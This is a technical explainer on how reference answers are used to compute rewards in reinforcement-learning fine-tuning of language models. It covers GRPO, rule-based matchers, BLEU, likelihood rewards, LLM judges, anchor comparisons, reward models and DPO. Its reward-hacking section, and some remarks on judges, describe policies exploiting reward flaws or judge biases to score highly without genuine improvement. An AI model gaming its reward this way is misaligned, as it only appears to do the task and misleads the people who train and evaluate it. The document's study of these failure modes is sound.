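# Reference answers as the basis of reward in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and what happens when the reference is weak

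## What it means to score answers against a reference

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers training questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In many training runs, the score comes from comparing the model's answer with a reference answer that the developers stored with the question before training began. The reference answer may come from a competition's answer key, an expert, or a stronger model. Training on preference pairs instead uses labels that mark which of two answers is better.

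Developers rarely check every reference answer, and some are bad. A bad answer's effect on the model depends on the scoring method.

### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible answer. This makes it a policy in reinforcement-learning terms, meaning a rule that sets how likely each action is. A rollout is one answer sampled from the policy during training, along with any reasoning the model writes first. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) split a response into a chain of reasoning steps, *c*, followed by a final answer, *a*. Scoring often compares only *a* with the reference.

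The reward is the number the rollout receives. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, state the whole arrangement compactly. For a question $x$ with stored answer $y$, the policy produces an answer $y_{\text{pred}}$ and receives

$$r = R(x, y_{\text{pred}}, y).$$

Training then increases the average of $r$ over the policy's own answers. The stored answer appears only inside $R$, so it influences the policy only through the score. The policy is not given the stored answer as input or trained to reproduce it word by word, as it would be in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

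The simplest $R$ is a matching reward, which is given for agreement with the reference answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one for about 26,000 mathematics questions that gives 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. The model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program can find it. A matcher is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether two answers are equal. When fixed rules cannot decide this, developers use a judge, which is another language model that scores the rollout. DeepSeek's team left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine automatically.

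### One training step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in much of the work on reference-based rewards. GRPO grades each rollout against the other rollouts for the same question.

Suppose the question is how many edges a cube has, and the reference answer is 12. The policy produces four rollouts, ending in 12, 15, 8 and 12, and the matcher gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from that mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5 as well. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the rollout's advantage is

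$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

which comes to +1, −1, −1 and +1. The algorithm now changes the model's weights so that the two rollouts ending in 12 become more probable and the other two less so. Real groups are larger. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 rollouts per question, and DeepSeek-R1 used 16, with 32 questions in each step.

A safeguard limits how far a single step can go. For each rollout the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that produced it, and then maximizes

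$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20% more probable, and one with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20% less probable.

The advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding the same amount to every reward in a group changes nothing. A reference answer can therefore influence training only by making the rewards differ between rollouts for the same question. If all of them get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the question yields no signal. The formula also gives rare successes large advantages. If one of 16 rollouts gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is about +3.9, while each of the others gets about −0.26. This is useful when the lone success is a correct solution to a hard problem,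 but it reinforces an error when the success is a mistake that matches one in the key.

In the basic version, every word of a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a rollout reaches the reference answer through two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both errors.

GRPO can use rewards from any source. The runs in *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model, a network that scores answers. Using GRPO with direct matching against stored answers became common only later.

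### Three things that share the name "reference"

The literature uses the word for three different objects, sometimes within a page of each other.

A *reference answer* is the stored answer to a training question, such as the 12 above. Papers also call it the gold answer, the ground truth or the annotation. These names can be misleading, because the scoring mechanism doesn't require the stored answer to be true.

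An *anchor response* is a reference answer that serves as an opponent. Open-ended questions have no single right reply to agree with, so developers store one reply, usually from another model, and pay the policy for doing better. This is a comparison reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a current example. Reflection, the company that trained Beam, paired each conversational prompt with one fixed anchor written by another model. A judge compared every rollout with that anchor and returned one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, which the training code mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody needs to believe that such an anchor is the best possible reply. Its job is to stay still while the rollouts vary. (A gold answer such as 12 is an anchor too in that broader sense, a fixed point for all rollouts to one question.)

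A *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before the current round of training, and is separate from the reference answer. It is used to compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which is subtracted from the training objective and grows as the trained policy's probabilities drift away from those of the reference policy. The penalty is meant to keep the model from changing too much as it is trained to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the frozen copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty but keeps the stored answers, so a training run can have reference answers without a reference policy. The penalty is also computed without the reference answer, so it does not distinguish drift toward a correct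 answer from drift toward a wrong one.

### The stored answer and the comparison

Any reference-based reward depends on a stored answer and a procedure that compares a rollout with it. Zhu and Kang (2026) state in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the reward is accurate only if both the annotation is correct and the equivalence check is reliable.

The key and the matcher can each fail while the other works perfectly. If the key lists 0.5 and a crude matcher compares characters, a rollout ending in 1/2 scores zero even though the key is right. A flawless matcher will reward 15 and reject the correct answer if the key mistakenly lists 15 for the cube. Both failures can look identical in the training log, as a zero beside a good answer, so someone has to read the question to tell which occurred.

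That zero is a false negative, because a good answer received no reward. A false positive occurs when a bad answer is rewarded. Either part of the reward can cause either error.

Zhu and Kang regard errors in the checking procedure as engineering problems that can often be fixed, and errors in the annotations as the lasting bottleneck. This is plausible for matchers, because one added rule for fractions fixes the scoring of every question with a fraction in it, while wrong reference answers have to be corrected one at a time. It is less convincing for judges, because a judge is a language model, and no short list of rules covers its biases and the errors it misses.

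### Wrong, incomplete and easily beaten references

A stored answer can be weak in three ways, and they do different things to the advantages.

A reference answer is *wrong* if it is false, as when the key lists 15 and the truth is 12. It is *incomplete* if it is true but leaves out other good answers. For instance, a question may ask for an integer whose square is 9, while the key lists 3 but not −3. A reference is *easily beaten* if it is so poor that nearly any rollout is better, as when the reference for an essay question is a mediocre essay. The following calculation uses groups of four rollouts, with a reward of either 0 or 1.

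| Stored answer | Rollouts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: 12 | 12, 15, 8, 12 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Wrong: 15 (truth: 12) | 12, 15, 8, 12 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Incomplete: 3 (also valid: −3) | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Easily beaten: a mediocre essay | four better essays of unequal quality | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Under the wrong key, both correct rollouts lose probability, and the one that shares the key's error gains more than a correct rollout gained under the correct key. This happens only if a rollout answers 15. If none does, all four rewards are zero and the question contributes no training signal. A wrong key therefore does more harm when the policy is inclined to make the same error.

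The incomplete key doesn't reward any false answers, but it makes the policy less likely to give a correct answer that the key omits. The policy learns to prefer one of 3 and −3 even though both are correct. The problem is worse for long answers than for short ones, because a summary or an explanation can be written well in many ways and the developers have usually stored only one.

If the judge only checks whether each essay beats the anchor, an easily beaten anchor gives all four essays full marks, even though some are better than others. The reward then gives training no direction. This is called saturation, when nearly all rollouts for a question get the same high reward. A finer scale of verdicts delays saturation but doesn't rule it out.

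Whether an anchor is easily beaten also depends on the policy it is compared with, so it can change during training, whereas a wrong key stays wrong throughout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that when Reflection trained Beam, anchors from models that were too weak had saturated before training began, and anchors from mid-sized models had saturated by the end.

The three weaknesses can occur together. For example, a mediocre reference essay may contain a false date. The error need not matter much under a comparison reward, since a rollout can beat the essay by giving the correct date, provided the judge notices. A matching reward, however, would train the model to repeat the false date.

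### Reward hacking

*DeepSeek-R1* describes reward hacking as a model exploiting flaws or biases in the reward function to score highly without meeting the human intent behind it. The paper reports a case in which the reward came from a model trained to score helpfulness, without using a reference answer. As training went on, this reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek's team used such preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage. For mathematics, code and logic, they used rule-based rewards because they considered neural reward models susceptible to hacking in large-scale training.

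A weak reference and reward hacking are separate problems, though they overlap. A policy that learns to answer 15 to the cube question has raised its reward without getting better at geometry, but the gain is limited to that question unless the key's errors follow a pattern. A policy can gain more from a flaw in the comparison procedure. If a judge favors some turn of phrase, using it raises the reward on every question the judge scores, even if all the stored answers are correct.

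### Early history

Scoring against references is older than current language models. By the mid-2010s, researchers in translation and summarization had large collections of human-written texts to compare outputs with. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, counted the short word sequences that an output shared with these references. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used both scores as rewards in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Google's engineers, in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), rewarded a variant of BLEU and subtracted the mean reward of 15 sampled translations, much as GRPO later subtracted the group mean. Their English-to-French BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 went from 4.46 to 4.44. The human test covered only 500 sentences, but the result led them to leave reinforcement learning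 out of their experiments on production data. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that training on ROUGE alone gave their highest ROUGE-1 score on news articles but their least readable summaries. Part of the problem was that the references were incomplete. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) points out that most large summarization datasets had only one reference summary per document. Mathematics suited the method better, because final answers are short and two correct ones can usually be shown to be equal. DeepSeek-R1 made answer matching prominent in January 2025. Its forerunner R1-Zero, trained with rule-based rewards and without supervised fine-tuning first, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition.

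## Five ways to compute the reward

Developers compute reference-based rewards in five main ways. Four measure how closely a rollout agrees with the reference answer. The fifth uses a judge to decide whether the rollout is better than the reference.

The five methods can give the same replies different rewards. In this example, the question is why the Moon always shows the same side to Earth.

- Reference: The Moon spins once in each orbit of the Earth.
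- Reply A, the same words: The Moon spins once in each orbit of the Earth.
- Reply B, a correct paraphrase: Its rotation takes as long as its trip around our planet.
- Reply C, fluent but wrong: The Moon spins once in each orbit of the Sun.

C differs from the reference by one word, while B has no word in common with it.

### Rule-based matching

A matcher extracts the final answer from the rollout, normalizes it by removing differences that don't matter, such as spacing and punctuation, and tests whether the result equals the reference. If $a$ is the rollout's final answer and $a^*$ is the reference answer, the reward is

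$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{norm}(a) \equiv \text{norm}(a^*) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\equiv$ stands for whatever equality test the developers programmed.

The matcher in *Omni-R1* (2026), a work on reasoning with images and text, first extracts the answer that follows a marker such as "Final Answer:". It then applies several tests, from most to least reliable. If both answers parse as numbers, including percentages, it compares the numbers. Otherwise it checks mathematical expressions for symbolic equivalence. It compares plain text last, using cautious criteria that can give partial credit for a close match. A few extra rules cover risky patterns such as multiple-choice labels.

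In the Moon example, A gets 1 while B and C get 0. The GRPO advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training penalizes the correct paraphrase as much as the wrong answer. Some developers give −1 instead of 0 for a mismatch, as Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) do in *Writing-Zero*. This doesn't change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

Matching takes almost no compute, since no neural network has to run. It suits short answers with a standard form, which are less common than one would expect from the popular mathematics datasets. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across many subjects the share was 45.4%.

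Matchers can reject correct answers even when the answers are numerical. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the reference lists ten integers, from −2 to 2 and from 10 to 14. A model gave the same integers but put them in two boxes instead of one, and two of the three matchers tested rejected the answer. Matchers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested two common matchers on general-science questions. Nearly everything they accepted was correct (precision of 1.00 and 0.98), but they accepted only 35% and 47% of the correct answers.

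How often a matcher makes such errors also depends on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of these errors, describes an audit in which four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers that had been rewritten into mathematically identical forms. Better rules can close much of that gap, but some cases have no general answer. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that whether 1 + 3.14 should count as equal to 1 + π depends on the question and the scoring criterion. A matcher that receives only the two expressions has no information about whether the question asked for an exact value.

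### Text overlap and embedding similarity

BLEU, the translation score that Google's engineers adapted as a reward in 2016, replaces the equality test with a count of shared word sequences. With the usual equal weights, it is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Here $p_n$ is the fraction of the reply's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. If the reply has $\ell$ words and the reference has $\ell^*$, BP is $e^{1-\ell^*/\ell}$ when $\ell < \ell^*$ and 1 otherwise.

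Reply C shares 9 of its 10 single words with the reference, 8 of its 9 two-word sequences, 7 of its 8 three-word sequences and 6 of its 7 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.6, and C's score is the fourth root of that, 0.88. A scores 1 and B scores 0. In a GRPO group of these three replies, the advantages are +0.84 for A, −1.41 for B and +0.57 for C. Training would therefore make C, the false statement, more probable and B, the true paraphrase, less probable.

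ROUGE works in the other direction and measures how much of the reference appears in the reply. C scores 0.9 on its single-word version. Su and colleagues also tried Jaccard similarity as a reward, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. C scores 0.8 on that measure. B still scores 0 on both measures.

*BERTScore* (2019) tries to give credit for paraphrase. A language model called BERT turns every word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in its context. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between word $i$ of the reply and word $j$ of the reference, for a reply of $\ell$ words and a reference of $\ell^*$ words. Each word is paired with its closest counterpart in the other text:

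$$P = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i}\max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\ell^*}\sum_{j}\max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

B now gets some reward, because "rotation" is close in meaning to "spins" and "planet" to "Earth". C would probably still score higher. Nine of its words match the reference exactly, and "Sun" is not far in meaning from "Earth", so the one word that makes C false lowers its average only a little.

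These scores are quick to compute. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that computing BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than running a reward model with 8 billion parameters. They also compared BLEU with human preferences on 889 prompts from a public site where users vote between two models' replies. With five reference answers per prompt, users preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the longer reply. Agreement with users depended heavily on the quality of the reference. It was over 72% with a single reference from a strong model, but 60.9% with one from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, which is worse than always picking the longer reply.

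Text overlap therefore suits long, open replies better than the Moon example suggests. When two replies differ in dozens of places, the better one often shares more of the reference's facts and layout. One of Chang and colleagues' prompts asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reply with headings for both languages and the value 6.1 scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. BLEU did poorly in mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different.

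### The likelihood of the reference

The policy itself can also supply the score. After the rollout's reasoning $c$, the training code puts the reference $a^*$ in the place of the rollout's own answer and reads off how probable the policy finds it. The reward is either that probability or its logarithm:

$$r_{\text{prob}} = \pi(a^* \mid x, c) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_{\text{log}} = \log \pi(a^* \mid x, c).$$

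Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, note that one pass of the model over the reference is enough to compute the reference's probability. Training needs no matcher or judge, and the policy doesn't have to write a final answer. They also note that if the policy wrote many answers after the same reasoning and an exact matcher scored each one, the average reward would be the reference's probability, $\pi(a^* \mid x, c)$.

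The score depends on the reasoning and the reference, not on the reply's final words. If A and B both follow the same sound reasoning, which works out that the Moon's spin must keep pace with its orbit around the Earth, they get the same reward, even though one repeats the reference and the other paraphrases it. C's reward can differ because its reasoning confuses the Moon's orbit with the Earth's.

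In an invented example where each word is one token, the policy gives every word of the reference a probability of 0.7 after the sound reasoning. After the confused reasoning, it gives the first nine words 0.7 each but "Earth" only 0.01.

| Reward | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.028 | 0.0004 |
| Log-probability | −3.57 | −7.82 |
| Average probability per token | 0.70 | 0.63 |

All three versions rank C last. The per-token average, which *RLPR* (2025) uses, does so by only a small margin, again because the one decisive word counts for a tenth of the score.

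The difference between probability and log-probability matters for long answers. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.7, a 200-word reference has a probability of about $10^{-31}$, and the differences between rollouts are just as tiny. The log-probability is about −71, which a computer handles easily. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that plain probability rewards stopped working on long answers, while log-probability worked on both long and short ones.

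Tang and colleagues derive the log-probability reward from a more basic goal, which is to make the reference probable whatever reasoning comes before it. The policy can reach $a^*$ through many lines of reasoning, so the total probability is an average over them:

$$\pi(a^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, c)\big].$$

The goal is to maximize the logarithm of this average. The difficulty is that a training step sees only a few samples of $c$, and the logarithm of a small sample's average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Jensen's inequality offers a way around this. The logarithm curves downward, so the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

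$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)\big].$$

The right-hand side is both a lower bound on the goal and the expected log-probability reward. Samples give an unbiased estimate of it, so training can raise it directly.

The gap between the two sides equals the KL divergence between the policy's distribution over reasoning, $\pi(c \mid x)$, and the distribution of reasoning given that the answer is $a^*$. The gap is zero when every line of reasoning makes the reference equally probable. In the Moon example, suppose the policy produces the sound reasoning two thirds of the time and the confused reasoning one third. The true value is then $\log(0.019) = -3.97$, while the bound is $\tfrac{2}{3}(-3.57) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-7.82) = -4.98$.

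Tang and colleagues narrow the gap by averaging over $n$ samples before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)} = \mathbb{E}_{c_1, \dots, c_n}\Big[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a^* \mid x, c_i)\Big].$$

With $n = 1$ this is the bound above. In the example, $n = 2$ raises it from −4.98 to −4.34, and it approaches −3.97 as $n$ grows.

The gradient of the single-sample bound, which determines how training changes the policy, has two parts:

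$$\log \pi(a^* \mid x, c)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x, c).$$

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes reasoning more probable if it leads toward the reference. In practice, Tang and colleagues subtract from each rollout's score the average score of the other rollouts for the same question. The second part arises because the policy that writes the reasoning also computes the score. It is a form of supervised learning that trains the policy to write the reference word for word after its reasoning.

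This second, supervised part is an exception to the rule that a stored answer influences the policy only through the score. With a matcher, a wrong stored answer has no effect unless some rollout makes the same error, but the supervised part teaches the policy to write the wrong answer even if no rollout does.

Likelihood rewards are most useful for references that are too long or too varied for a matcher, such as mathematical proofs. Their main limitation is taking the reference's wording as the target. A proof that takes a different but equally valid route makes the reference proof less probable, so it receives a lower reward.

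### A judge that sees the reference

Developers can also give a language model the question, the reference and the rollout's answer, and have it decide whether the two answers agree. Su and colleagues instruct their judge to output only 1 or 0. If $v$ is that verdict, the binary reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They also define a soft reward, which uses the judge's confidence. The reward is the probability of the token 1 when the verdict is 1, and one minus the probability of the token 0 when the verdict is 0. If the judge rejects C with 95% confidence, C therefore gets 0.05 instead of 0.

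A competent judge scores the three Moon replies as a person would, giving 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. None of the earlier methods can do this from the replies alone. But this method requires one judge call per rollout, so a training step with the batch size used in *DeepSeek-R1*, 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, would need 512 calls.

This method suits answers that have a definite meaning but can be written in many ways. The reference answers in Su and colleagues' school mathematics data average between 34 and 54 words, because they mix the result with explanation or answer several sub-questions. Those in MATH, a standard benchmark, average 1.3 words. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and it agreed closely with GPT-4o on which answers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). To reduce the computation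 needed, they trained a model about a tenth the size on 160,000 of its verdicts.

A matcher tends to err by rejecting correct answers, while a language-model judge tends to err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 problems from MATH in which the matcher rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. These false positives are more dangerous in training than in a one-off test, because a policy can learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that a judge accepts. The matcher is usually the better choice for short numerical answers, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong judge becomes important when the answers are harder to check.

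The judge decides only whether two answers are equivalent, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is true. A wrong reference therefore leads to wrong rewards even with a good judge, just as it does with a good matcher. If the reference were "Sun", C would get the reward.

### Comparison with an anchor

For open-ended questions, the judge can instead compare the rollout with the anchor and pick the better one. With a single anchor, the simplest reward is 1 if the rollout wins and 0 if it loses, though Reflection's scale for Beam is finer, with five verdicts.

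Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, get finer rewards by using several anchors. The reward for rollout $i$ is the number of wins it scores against the $n$ anchors, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$r_i = \alpha\,(w_{i1} + w_{i2} + \dots + w_{in}).$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is 1 if the judge prefers rollout $i$ to anchor $k$, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If this were the only reward, GRPO's normalization would cancel $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ matters in some of their runs because they add a separate reward of 1 for correct formatting, and with eight anchors the most a rollout can get from the comparisons is 0.8.

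Suppose the Moon question has three anchors: the original reference, the vague "Because of the Earth's gravity", and the false "The Moon does not spin". A and B each beat the last two. A is identical to the original reference and B is equally good, so the verdict against that anchor is nearly random, and each scores 0.2 or 0.3. C loses to the first anchor and should lose to the second. It might beat the third, which is also false, so it scores 0 or 0.1.

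Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to the reply shown first in about 60% of cases, so Wang and colleagues put the rollout and the anchor in random order.

The judge compares each of the $m$ rollouts with each of the $n$ anchors separately, so scoring one question takes $m \times n$ calls. Wang and colleagues' main experiments use eight rollouts and eight anchors, which makes 64 calls. If the judge votes eight times on each pair to reduce noise, the total rises to 512.

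Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to make fewer calls than judging every pair of rollouts, which takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls for $m$ rollouts. They say this number grows like $m \log m$, but it grows with the square of $m$. Anchors need fewer calls only when the number of anchors, $n$, is less than $(m-1)/2$. With eight rollouts, the all-pairs method takes 28 calls. The anchor runs were still faster, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, but fewer calls can't be the reason at those settings. Writing the anchors in advance keeps that work out of the training loop, but it doesn't remove any comparisons.

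Other designs use no anchor. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits the rollouts into random pairs and has the judge pick a winner in each, which takes only $m/2$ calls. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, run repeated knockout tournaments among the rollouts. They compare rollouts because absolute scores are hard to calibrate. A judge's 7 out of 10 may not mean the same thing for two different questions, or at two stages of training.

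Developers who do use an anchor have to decide where it comes from. Wang and colleagues generate their anchors with a frozen reference policy before training and keep them throughout. Jia and colleagues, who train models for creative writing, draw one rollout at random from the current group and compare the whole group with it. A rollout gets +1 if it beats this temporary anchor in every vote and −1 otherwise, and that score is used directly as the advantage. If the anchor is an unusually good or bad rollout, nearly all the scores are the same, and the training code discards the question for that step. With 16 rollouts and their threshold of 0.6, the code keeps a question if 4 to 12 rollouts beat the anchor.

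Jia and colleagues first considered keeping a good reply from an earlier group as the anchor for the next round. They rejected this because the policy improves quickly, so a fixed reply soon becomes a weak comparison and hinders further learning. An anchor from the current group improves along with the policy.

Wang and colleagues object to drawing anchors from the current policy because each update also makes the anchors stronger. The reward for a reply can then fall even though its quality hasn't changed. Anchors from a frozen model keep the standard constant.

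Both effects are real, but the moving standard seems the smaller problem under GRPO. Every rollout in a group is compared with the same anchor, so it matters less that a win means something different late in training than it did early on. A static anchor, however, can saturate as the policy improves. Using several anchors of varied quality delays this, because a rollout that beats the weak ones may still lose to the strong ones.

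### Matching rewards and comparison rewards

The first four methods give matching rewards, which are highest when the reply agrees with the reference in value, wording, likelihood or meaning. Comparison with an anchor gives a comparison reward, which depends on whether the reply is better than the reference.

The difference shows when a reply is better than the reference. The Moon reference is true, but it doesn't explain why the Moon's spin matches its orbit. A fourth reply, D, does: "The Moon spins once in each orbit of the Earth, because tides slowed its spin until the two matched." The table assumes that D follows the same sound reasoning as A and B and the judges make no mistakes.

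| Method | Kind of reward | A: same words | B: paraphrase | C: wrong | D: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matching | Matching | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU | Matching | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Log-probability of the reference | Matching | −3.57 | −3.57 | −7.82 | −3.57 |
| Judge that sees the reference | Matching | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Win count over three anchors | Comparison | 0.2 or 0.3 | 0.2 or 0.3 | 0 or 0.1 | 0.3 |

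No matching reward gives D more than A. The judge gives both the same score, and the likelihood reward doesn't depend on D's final words. BLEU and exact matching score D lower because of its extra clause, and BLEU even ranks it below the false reply. A matching reward reaches its maximum when the reply agrees with the reference, so a reply can't earn more by going further. Only the comparison reward can put D ahead, because D is certain to beat all three anchors, while A and B have to win a coin toss.

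This ceiling is harmless for many questions. No answer to the question about the cube's edges is better than 12, and a policy can still reason more clearly or briefly than the person who wrote the key. The ceiling matters for explanations, summaries and advice, where the stored reply is only one attempt and the policy may already be able to write a better one.

A comparison reward has a different weakness, because a reply can win without being correct. If "The Moon does not spin" were the only anchor, C could earn the full reward for being the more sophisticated of two false statements. A matching reward would give C nothing if the reference were correct and the judge reliable.

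## How this differs from training on preference pairs

An anchor comparison and a preference pair both record that one answer is better than another, but a preference pair can hold any two answers to the question, not just a fresh rollout and the stored reference. Developers usually label the pairs before training starts. They then either fit a reward model to the labels and train the policy against it by reinforcement learning, or train the policy directly on the pairs.

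### Fitting a reward model

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories and summarize texts. They asked people to pick the best of four answers because people struggled to score single answers consistently. Even so, the researchers agreed with one another's choices only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

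With two answers instead of four, the usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

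Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better answer 73%. A network $r_\phi$ learns the scores by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the network puts $y_w$ ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts $y_l$ ahead by 1.

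Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write answers that the network scores highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty against the reference policy, with weight $\beta$. Here the penalty also keeps the policy from producing answers that the network can't score reliably, since the network learned from the answers of an early model. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting labels on the current policy's answers and refitting the network. On one of their two summarization datasets, people preferred the resulting policy over one trained only on the original labels in 71% of comparisons.

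### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has a known best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

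$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a question, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between such answers. It therefore cancels. With the policy in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a score that the policy itself gives each answer:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

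Let $\hat r_w$ be the score of the preferred answer and $\hat r_l$ that of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big].$$

The first score measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the frozen reference policy, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of $y_w$ and halved that of $y_l$, the difference between the scores is 0.14 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

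The direction in which one pair moves the policy is

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ is 0.5 at the start of training. It shrinks as $\hat r_w$ rises above $\hat r_l$ and grows if $\hat r_w$ falls below $\hat r_l$.

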